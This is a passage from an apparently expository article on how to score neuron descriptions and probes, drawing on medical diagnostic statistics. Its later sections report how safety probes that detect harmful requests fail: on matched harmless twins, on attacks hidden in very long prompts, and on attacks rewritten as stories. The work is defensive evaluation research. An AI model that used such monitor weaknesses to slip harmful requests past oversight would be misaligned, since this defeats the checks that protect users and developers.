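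They ran both tests on real units in eight settings, including hidden and output neurons of image classifiers, probes for bird features, and output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. They also simulated ideal units, which match their concept exactly, at five base rates from 49.9% down to 0.01%. A fall in a measure counted if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure had to fall for more than 90% of units, real and ideal, in both tests.

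The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Researchers usually compute this area as average precision. They go down the ranking from the highest activation, record the PPV at each input that has the concept, and average these values.

In the table, each cell gives the percentage of real units, then of ideal units, whose score fell.

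| Measure | Name in the paper | Labels deleted | False labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 | Pass |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | Pass |
| Intersection over union | IoU | 93.6 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | Pass |
| AUPRC, unit as truth | AUPRC | 95.6 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 | Pass |
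| AUPRC, concept as truth | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 / 100 | 95.6 / 89.5 | Borderline |
| PPV | Recall | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 | Fail |
| Sensitivity | Precision | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 | Fail |
| (PPV + NPV) / 2 | Balanced accuracy | 98.7 / 100 | 53.7 / 60 | Fail |
| (Sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 / 60 | 99.5 / 100 | Fail |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8 / 60 | 100 / 100 | Fail |
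| AUROC, unit as truth | AUC | 95.0 / 100 | 59.2 / 60 | Fail |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8 / 60 | 70.4 / 69.7 | Fail |

The paper's "AUC" compares the concept labels of active and inactive inputs to see which are higher. It fails one test, and the usual AUROC fails the opposite test.

An entry of 60 for ideal units means the score fell at three of the five base rates. The 45.7% for sensitivity is close to chance because deleting labels at random leaves sensitivity unchanged on average, so it rises about as often as it falls.

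Because errors in real descriptions aren't random, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests for one image classifier with actual subcategories and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Every measure that had passed before passed again.

### Why the failures come from rarity

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain a concept, and an ideal unit is active on exactly those 100. Deleting half the labels turns 50 hits into apparent false positives. Adding 100 false labels creates 100 apparent misses.

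| Measure | Correct labels | Half deleted | 100 false ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| PPV | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| NPV | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The 50 false positives are half of the unit's positives, so PPV drops to 0.50. But they are only 0.5% of the 9,950 inputs now labelled negative, so specificity hardly changes, and neither does any measure that depends on false positives only through specificity. For an ideal unit and a base rate π, deleting half of the labels lowers AUROC by

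π / [2(2 − π)].

This is 0.0025 at a base rate of 1%, which still counts as a fall, but only 0.00025 at 0.1%, which is too small to count. The measures that pass leave out the true negatives or give them little weight, so they still fall by a large amount no matter how rare the concept is.

Correlation passes for a reason that is easy to see when activations are simply on or off. Its square is then the product of two familiar quantities:

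correlation² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1).

Deleting labels lowers the second factor, and adding false ones lowers the first.

The ordinary AUPRC, computed with the concept as truth, fails only for ideal units when the base rate is about one half. At that base rate, doubling the labels marks nearly every input as positive, so any ranking has an area close to 1.

Accuracy is the worst measure for rare concepts, since a unit that is never active is 99% accurate for a concept found in 1% of inputs. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 instead for this reason. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still uses accuracy. A language model uses a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature, and one analysis keeps only descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. The difficulty of reaching 0.7 depends on the share of texts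 that activate the feature. If a fifth do, predicting "inactive" every time gives an accuracy of 0.8.

The case against AUROC is weaker than the word "fail" suggests, because the verdict depends on how large a fall one chooses to count. For the output neurons of one image classifier, deleting labels lowered AUROC by more than 0.001 in 21% of cases, but by more than 0.0001 in 78%. Reporting both sensitivity and specificity also shows the change, because one of the two changes in each test, but only if they are given to enough decimal places. A specificity of 0.995 looks almost perfect, yet it means that the likelihood ratio of the ideal unit has dropped from infinity to 199.

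AUROC barely changes when labels are missing, and in some cases this even helps. When researchers generate positive examples and use ordinary data as negatives, some of the negatives contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that a measure unaffected by missing labels is desirable here, though they advise against relying on it alone.

### Top-and-random sampling

Labelling every input is expensive, so some studies score a description on a small sample, half of it the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and half chosen at random. OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL used five passages of each kind. Correlation passes both label tests on a uniform sample, but it failed the extra labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Adding extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60.3% of real units and 43.6% of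 ideal ones.

The sample has a very different base rate from the data. For example, if a unit is active on 1% of inputs and its description covers those inputs and as many others, its true sensitivity is 0.50. The sample's 25 top inputs are all hits, and its 25 random inputs contain on average 0.25 hits and 0.25 misses, so the expected sensitivity in the sample is about 25.25/25.5 = 0.99. The concept's base rate is 2% in the data and about 51% in the sample, and the unit correctly detects nearly all of the extra positives. Correlation rises from 0.70 in the data to about 0.99 in the sample.

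Most samples contain no misses at all. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.22,

so 78% of samples give this faulty description a perfect score. In the simulation, the score fell for 22.6% of ideal units at this base rate. At a base rate of 0.1% the formula gives 2.5%, and the simulation gave 2.7%. This is the same weakness that Huang and colleagues illustrated with the neuron for "2000". EleutherAI, a research group that develops methods for scoring descriptions, likewise warns that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak check on what medicine calls sensitivity.

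Oversampling the active inputs is harmless if each input's weight in the calculation offsets its higher chance of selection. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, used such weights, although Oikarinen and colleagues list it among the studies that use top-and-random sampling.

The correction can also make human labelling affordable. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that labelling a whole image collection for one description would cost about $600. They instead sampled more often from images that activated the unit and that an image-text model rated as likely to contain the concept. By weighting each image by the inverse of its chance of selection, they estimated the correlation as accurately as a uniform sample with about 30 times as many labels.

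Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so false labels could far outnumber the real cases of a rare concept. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings, starting from a low probability that the concept is present. This cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

### Units whose function is known

Passing the label tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose correct description they knew, mostly output neurons, which a network's designers assign to a category in advance. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description, and checked whether the correct pairings scored higher than the wrong ones. A result of 1 means that all of them did, and guessing gives about 0. (This result is itself an AUPRC, because very few of the pairings are correct.)

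The table gives the average over all ten settings and the results for two of them. In one, the concepts are ImageNet categories, including broader ones such as a parent category of several breeds. In the other, they are features of birds, each present in at least 5% of the photographs.

| Measure | Average | ImageNet with broad categories | Features of birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
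| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC, unit as truth | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| F1 or intersection over union | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| (Sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC, concept as truth | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

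F1 and intersection over union share a row because they always rank descriptions in the same order. Correlation does best, but the measures that passed the label tests don't consistently do better than those that failed. For example, F1 passed but does no better here than the average of sensitivity and specificity, which failed. AUROC is among the best measures for the bird features, which is consistent with the explanation that it does poorly when concepts are rare. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the ranking may be different for hidden neurons.

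PPV performs very poorly once the candidates include broad categories, because a unit that detects dogs scores at least as high for "animal" as for "dog". The ordinary AUPRC, which treats the concept as the truth, also performs very poorly, probably because its value for an uninformative unit equals the concept's base rate, which favors common concepts. If the unit's activity is treated as the truth instead, this baseline is the share of inputs on which the unit counts as active, which is the same for every description.

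Despite its high score, cosine similarity is flawed because it depends on the unit's average activation, which the network can offset in the next layer. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird units, the result for cosine fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other measure changed. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the averages first.

### Scores that change with the probe set

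A diagnostic statistician would object to most of the measures that pass. They respond to rare errors because they depend on the base rate, so their values also change when the unit stays the same and the collection doesn't. The invented butterfly unit, at a threshold of 20, has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If those rates hold, its scores are:

| Base rate | AUROC | F1 | Intersection over union | Correlation |
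|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

(The correlation is for the unit's yes-or-no verdicts at that threshold.) *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for AUROC on these grounds and writes F1 in terms of the base rate. With sensitivity Se and false-positive rate FPR, its formula simplifies to

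F1 = 2·Se / [1 + Se + FPR × (1 − π)/π].

The last term grows without limit as the concept becomes rarer. Two equally good units may therefore have an F1 of 0.71 in one paper and 0.24 in another.

This rules out ranking F1 scores from different papers against each other, but not comparing descriptions on a single probe set, which is the main use Oikarinen and colleagues have in mind. Medical researchers avoid the problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately and applying the base rate later, when someone needs a PPV for a particular clinic.

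### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Machine-learning researchers often say that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for instance, warns that the abundant negatives can dominate AUROC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 424 papers that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, more than half cite no paper that argues for it.

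McDermott and colleagues derived how the two measures differ. Set the threshold at the activation of each positive input in turn, note the false-positive rate there, and average:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR / share of all inputs above threshold].

AUPRC divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of inputs that score above it. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there lower AUPRC the most. AUROC weights errors equally wherever they occur in the ranking.

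Suppose two of 100 photographs show butterflies, and a unit ranks them 2nd and 50th. Moving either one up a place raises AUROC from 0.750 to 0.755. Moving the first butterfly from 2nd to 1st raises average precision from 0.27 to 0.52, while moving the other from 50th to 49th raises it by only 0.0004. Which improvement matters more depends on how the unit will be used, not just on how rare the concept is. Someone who will inspect only the top result cares about the item ranked 2nd, while someone screening for a dangerous condition, where every miss is harmful, may care more about the one ranked 50th.

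Because AUPRC gives more weight to high-ranking errors, it can also favour one group over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking most improved AUPRC. The 5% group gained, and in one version of the experiment the 1% group's AUROC fell. When they chose changes by AUROC instead, both groups improved. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Similarly, if harmful requests are common in the English part of a test set and rare in the Welsh part, tuning a probe for AUPRC could improve it mainly on English.

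This analysis also explains much of the result in the missing labels test. The false positives it creates are inputs on which the unit is active, so they rank at the top. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is 0.5% and the unit is active on 1% of inputs. AUPRC falls to 0.50 because it divides the false-positive rate by the share of inputs on which the unit is active, while AUROC uses the false-positive rate directly. Oikarinen and colleagues have good reason to care about errors at the top, because people form their idea of a unit from those inputs. But that reason is specific to judging descriptions and doesn't make AUPRC the better measure for every rare concept.

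Another complaint is that AUROC looks too good when positive cases are rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) responds that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else, and that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. McDermott and colleagues rightly consider the height of a score irrelevant for choosing between models, but it matters more for a claim about a single unit, because readers may take an AUROC of 0.99 to mean that most of the unit's positive calls are correct.

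A report can include both AUROC and average precision. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses AUROC to compare complications with different base rates, and average precision to describe the patients ranked highest. It also divides average precision by the base rate to show the gain over a random ranking. This ratio still isn't comparable across base rates, because its maximum is 2 when half of the cases are positive and 1,000 when one in 1,000 is.

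### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the unit miss the concept, and how often is it active without it? | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Threshold, and the number of inputs with and without the concept |
| When the unit is active on an input from this collection, how likely is the concept? | PPV | Threshold and base rate |
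| Do inputs with the concept tend to have higher activations? | AUROC | Sensitivity at a false-positive rate the user can accept |
| Which of several descriptions fits the unit best? | Correlation, or F1 at a fixed threshold | How the inputs were sampled |
| How good are the top-ranked inputs that a reviewer will check? | Average precision | Base rate |

A paper that claims a unit detects a concept should report the measures in the first row, whatever else it reports. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate can't be calculated from an F1 score alone. At a base rate of 10%, the butterfly unit has an F1 of 0.71, and so does a unit with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the butterfly unit's F1 falls to 0.03 and the other unit's to 0.10.

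## How curated probe sets flatter a unit

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are averages over the inputs in the probe set, so they depend on which inputs it contains, even though they don't depend directly on the base rate. If every photograph of a butterfly shows one large butterfly in the centre, and all the other photographs show furniture, a mediocre unit will look excellent. Medical researchers call the mix of easy and hard cases in a study its spectrum, and have known since the 1970s that it affects the measured accuracy of a test.

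### The very ill and the healthy

Promising diagnostic tests have often disappointed once doctors began to use them. Ransohoff and Feinstein offered an explanation in 1978: a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease (summarised in Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). Researchers often try a new test on patients with advanced disease and on healthy volunteers. But doctors rarely need a test to tell these groups apart. They order tests for patients they are unsure about, such as those with early disease or with a different illness that causes similar symptoms.

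Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Each person has a true level X of some substance and has the disease if X reaches a cut-off, such as 7.0 mmol/L of fasting glucose for diabetes. The test measures X with some error. For someone with a true level of 12, only a large error would change the result, but for someone at 6.9 a small one could. The test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. In simulated populations where 20% had the disease, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when X followed a single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% when the population consisted of two well-separated groups.

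False positives also come from related conditions. A high level of B-type natriuretic peptide in the blood suggests heart failure, but kidney failure can raise it too. A study with only healthy controls would not reveal these false positives.

Even after correcting for the base rate, a PPV can be too high if the sensitivity and specificity come from a curated sample. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection, which 10% of the relevant patients have. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. Another tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At a base rate of 10%, the first study's figures give a PPV of 78% and the second's give 50%. A doctor who relied on the first study would therefore be far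 too confident in a positive result.

### How much curation inflates accuracy

Pavlou and colleagues compare two analyses, published in 1999 and 2006, that measured this effect across many medical studies. Both use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative likelihood ratio. The invented butterfly unit has a diagnostic odds ratio of 76 at a threshold of 20.

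The 1999 analysis covered 184 studies and found that the diagnostic odds ratio was three times as high in those that recruited patients and controls separately as in those that recruited them together (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 corresponds to about 87% for both. The 2006 analysis found a diagnostic odds ratio 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but it included only five such studies, so the interval is wide (0.6 to 37).

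Both analyses compare different studies, which may also differ in other ways. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, isolated the effect by changing the spectrum within one study. They had blood samples from 856 residents of a German county. Their reference standard was a laboratory measure of how well each sample blocked the coronavirus, with values of 20 or more counted as positive. They calculated the accuracy of several antibody tests on all the samples, then removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100 and recalculated it on the remaining 615. They had fixed these limits in advance and ran the comparison only once.

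| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear-cut samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| The team's own IgG test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Without the borderline samples, the share of positives that the YHLO test missed fell from 14.7% to 4.1%. Specificity hardly changed because it was already close to 100%. The figures for the clear-cut samples resembled those the manufacturers had published. Early in the pandemic, developers had mostly validated such tests on blood from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and on stored blood collected before the virus existed.

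Selection doesn't always make such a difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pools nine studies, four of which included controls not suspected of having the disease. Leaving those four out did not materially change the results. The remaining five gave a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 80%, but the interval for sensitivity, 59% to 92%, is too wide to rule out a moderate effect of selection.

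### When a difference becomes a bias

A test can be more accurate in one group of people than in another. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this a "spectrum effect" rather than "spectrum bias", because the variation is a real property of the test. Bias arises when someone uses the accuracy measured in one group as an estimate for another.

The smear test for cervical cancer illustrates the difference. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) analysed data from 1,320 women who attended routine screening and 461 whom doctors had referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear.

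| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |

Each row is a fair description of its own group, but a spectrum that is too hard can mislead about another group as badly as one that is too easy. At screening, 5.3% of the women had the condition, and a woman with a positive smear had about a 41% probability of having it. The clinic's likelihood ratio would have put that probability at about 12%.

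Part of the gap existed because the people reading the slides knew each woman's history. When pathologists reread the slides without this information, specificity at the clinic rose from 60% to 77%.

Elie and Coste call variation "bias" only when it changes the likelihood ratios, because that change leads a doctor to misjudge a patient's probability of disease. Sensitivity and specificity can both vary between groups while the likelihood ratios stay about the same.

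To know how a test performs in a particular group, researchers have to measure it there, because no rule of thumb can correct for a different spectrum of patients. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 tests and found no consistent pattern in how sensitivity and specificity changed with referral. Referral is usually expected to raise sensitivity, because the disease is more advanced, and to lower specificity, because the patients without it are more likely to have something similar. But for all seven signs and symptoms in the analysis, estimated sensitivity was higher before referral, by 3 to 30 percentage points, although most of the confidence intervals overlapped.

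### Clear positives and unrelated negatives

Researchers who build a probe set often collect inputs that plainly contain the concept and add random ones. This is the same design as testing a diagnostic on very ill patients and healthy volunteers. Generated positives tend to be obvious, and random text rarely comes close to the concept. Removing ambiguous cases makes the labels more reliable, as it did when Huang and colleagues checked their generated sentences by hand. But it may also raise the measured accuracy, as removing the 241 blood samples did.

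To see how much the negatives matter, suppose that in the invented example, 50 of the 900 photographs without a butterfly show moths or orange flowers.

| Photographs without a butterfly | Number | Above threshold | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths and orange flowers | 50 | 30 | 60% | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 850 | 15 | 1.8% | 45 |
| All | 900 | 45 | 5% | 16 |

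The unit, its threshold and its sensitivity of 0.80 are the same in every row. A researcher who took negatives only from "everything else" would report a likelihood ratio of 45. A biologist using the unit to separate butterflies from moths would find that a positive result means almost nothing. If h is the share of negatives that resemble the concept, the overall rate is a weighted average:

false-positive rate = h × (rate on look-alikes) + (1 − h) × (rate on the rest).

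Here h is 50/900, or 5.6%. A probe set of random inputs keeps h low, so a unit can fail on most look-alikes and still have a low overall failure rate.

Sensitivity is also an average, taken over butterflies that are large and central and others that are small, blurred or half hidden. A set of typical examples can also fail to show that a unit misses entire subtypes of a concept.

The probe set can influence which concept researchers assign to a unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences from one collection often seemed to share a simple theme, but another collection could suggest a different theme for the same neuron. One reason, they argued, is that each common collection covers only a small part of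 the range of possible English sentences.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found something similar for images. They applied Network Dissection, which labels a neuron by its overlap with annotated objects, to a scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. Of the 123 neurons they labelled, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other neurons received nearly the same label, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

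When Ramaswamy and colleagues scored a neuron in one dataset for the label it had received in the other, the score was usually below 0.04, the method's minimum for a detector. This is evidence against the explanation that these neurons respond to several concepts and each dataset reveals a different one. The two datasets also differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

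Probes also depend on the probe set. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one probe on each of the two datasets. The probes worked on their own images, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. A probe's AUROC on its own images therefore didn't show that training on other images would produce a different direction.

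### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Several AI developers want to use probes to recognise harmful requests. Researchers usually test such a probe on a list of blatantly harmful requests and a list of everyday ones. The two lists differ in topic and vocabulary as well as intent. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests what happens when the topic no longer reveals whether a request is harmful.

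Schwarz built one probe for each of five open-weight language models. To build a probe, Schwarz ran 100 harmful requests from a dataset called AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca through the model. For each request, Schwarz took the highest value of each activation across all the tokens, giving a list of numbers z. The probe's direction v points from the average of these lists for harmless requests, μ_harmless, to the average for harmful ones, μ_harmful:

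v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖, score = v · z.

Schwarz used another 100 requests of each kind to choose the layer and the threshold, setting the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests scored above it. The probe and the threshold then stayed fixed.

The broad test used 320 more AdvBench requests and 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting models that refuse too readily. The harder test, Twin-70, used 70 pairs of requests. In each pair, the requests have the same topic and similar phrasing, but only one is for harmful help. For instance, one person may want to analyse a malicious program in an authorised investigation, while another wants to adapt it for an attack. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one.

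| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, Twin-70 | Sensitivity, Twin-70 | False-positive rate, Twin-70 | False-positive rate, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 0% |

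These probes look almost perfect on the broad test. On the pairs, however, the Llama probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.01. The best probe, for Qwen 2.5 32B, had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The probes flagged almost none of the XSTest requests, which are also meant to be hard negatives, so a probe can pass one set of hard negatives and fail another.

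The probes still carried some information about harm. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. A threshold can still be useless in this case because the topic also affects the score. Suppose a harmful request about explosives scores 12 and its harmless twin 11, while a harmful request about tax fraud scores 8 and its twin 7. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the tax fraud also flags the legitimate question about explosives.

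### Why a new threshold was not enough

When Shire and Kim updated a model but kept the probe fixed, resetting the threshold solved most of the problem. Schwarz also reset the threshold, using five-fold cross-validation on the pairs, but the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other ways of fitting a probe to the same broad data produced fewer false positives but more false negatives. Schwarz tried logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier, each with a threshold set by the same rule. These probes flagged 0% to 21% of the harmless requests in Twin-70 but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

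Schwarz trained two classifiers that never saw the network's activations, one on the words in each request and the other on short sequences of characters. On the broad test their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify the harmful requests. On Twin-70 they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to chance. A high AUROC on the broad test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harmful intent. The probes lost less accuracy on Twin-70 than the text classifiers did, though, so they probably picked up something beyond vocabulary.

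The activations do contain enough information to separate the pairs. For three of the models, Schwarz trained new classifiers on the pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. Their AUROCs were between 0.980 and 0.995, and between 0.930 and 0.982 on two further collections of pairs. But a classifier trained only on the words of the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations to text-based predictions did not clearly improve them on Twin-70. The new classifiers may have learned to recognise harmful intent or habits of phrasing in the generated pairs.

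More varied training data may also help. Schwarz built other probes from a collection of 3,008 requests covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, without using any labels from the pairs. With thresholds set on separate requests from that collection, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. They also used different methods for fitting and for combining tokens, so the data may not be the only reason for these results. On three other collections of pairs, their sensitivity ranged from 56% to 91%.

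Schwarz set four criteria in advance for an "entanglement wall": a strong result on broad data, a clear loss of AUROC on the pairs, a threshold that fails, and errors that remain after resetting it. Three of the five probes met all four. The two Qwen probes gave mixed evidence because the intervals around their remaining errors extended below the required 20%. For the larger Qwen model, the interval around the loss of AUROC also extended below the required 0.10.

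The pairs also have weaknesses. Schwarz alone assigned the final labels. A language model that labeled each request in isolation agreed with 94% of them, and leaving out the disputed pairs changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02. But the model rated the phrasing of the two requests as similar in only 72% of pairs, so they are less closely matched than intended. The main result doesn't depend on Twin-70 alone, though. On three other collections, with 380 pairs in total, the original probes at their original thresholds flagged between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests.

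### Probes for Gemini under changed conditions

Kramár, Engels and colleagues faced the same problem at Google DeepMind when building probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They tested each monitor separately on several kinds of input, including ordinary coding requests, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and attacks buried in very long prompts. One of the harmless questions is about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The table compares four probes with a language model instructed to classify the request.

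| Monitor | False positives, ordinary requests | False positives, look-alikes | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
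| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Every monitor flagged look-alikes about ten or more times as often as it flagged ordinary requests. A test set containing only ordinary requests would not have shown this. The gap is much smaller than the one Schwarz found, perhaps partly because Kramár and colleagues had included look-alikes in the training data.

The last column shows the effect of using only easy positives. A linear probe with a sensitivity of 86% on short attacks caught fewer than 1% of attacks in long prompts. The probe averages its score over all tokens, and the harmless long prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a prompt that long, those tokens get about 1/9,000 of the weight in the average.

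Taking the highest score among the tokens avoids this dilution but gives harmless prompts more chances to cross the threshold. One probe of this type missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, and it flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. It was not trained on long prompts, which had made training 22 times as expensive.

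Accuracy on long prompts did not carry over to attacks disguised in other ways. When a language model rewrote the attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by this work, but Kramár and colleagues don't consider deliberate evasion a solved problem.

### Whether matched pairs are too hard

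A developer could object that matched pairs are just as artificial as random negatives. Every harmless request in Twin-70 is about a dangerous topic, and half of the requests are harmful, whereas most chatbot users want help with an email or a recipe. Judging a probe by the pairs alone could therefore repeat the mistake of judging the smear test by its results at the referral clinic.

The objection is right about overall error rates, and Schwarz doesn't offer the pairs as an estimate for natural traffic. The weighted average from the butterfly example shows how much the mix matters. The next table assumes that a probe flags harmless requests on dangerous topics at its Twin-70 rate and all other harmless requests at its XSTest rate, which was zero for both models.

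| Share of harmless requests that are on dangerous topics | Llama 3.1 8B, overall false-positive rate | Qwen 2.5 32B, overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 49% | 34% |

The same probe might be tolerable in a general chatbot and useless in a tool for security analysts. (With only 250 XSTest requests, the true rate on other requests could be as high as 1.5%, which would dominate the first two rows.)

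Even with a low overall rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose a service receives ten legitimate requests on the same topics for every harmful one. The Llama probe would flag nearly all eleven, so its PPV would be at most 9%, even if it flagged no requests on other topics. The false alarms would also mainly affect people with a professional reason to ask, such as security researchers and content moderators.

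The right spectrum of test cases depends on the claim. If a developer says that a probe will raise few false alarms in a particular service, the evidence should come from a sample of that service's traffic, in its natural proportions. If the claim is that the probe detects harmful requests, the test has to rule out that it detects dangerous topics instead. Random traffic is poor evidence for this because it contains few harmless requests about dangerous topics, whereas matched pairs supply many.

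Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind of negative, as Kramár and colleagues do. Combining the rates into a single figure requires deciding how much each kind of error matters. When choosing their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of the rate on look-alikes, because they considered it acceptable to flag a look-alike occasionally. A company that sells a tool to security analysts would probably choose different weights, and could apply them to the same rates.

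## Why specific features miss cases

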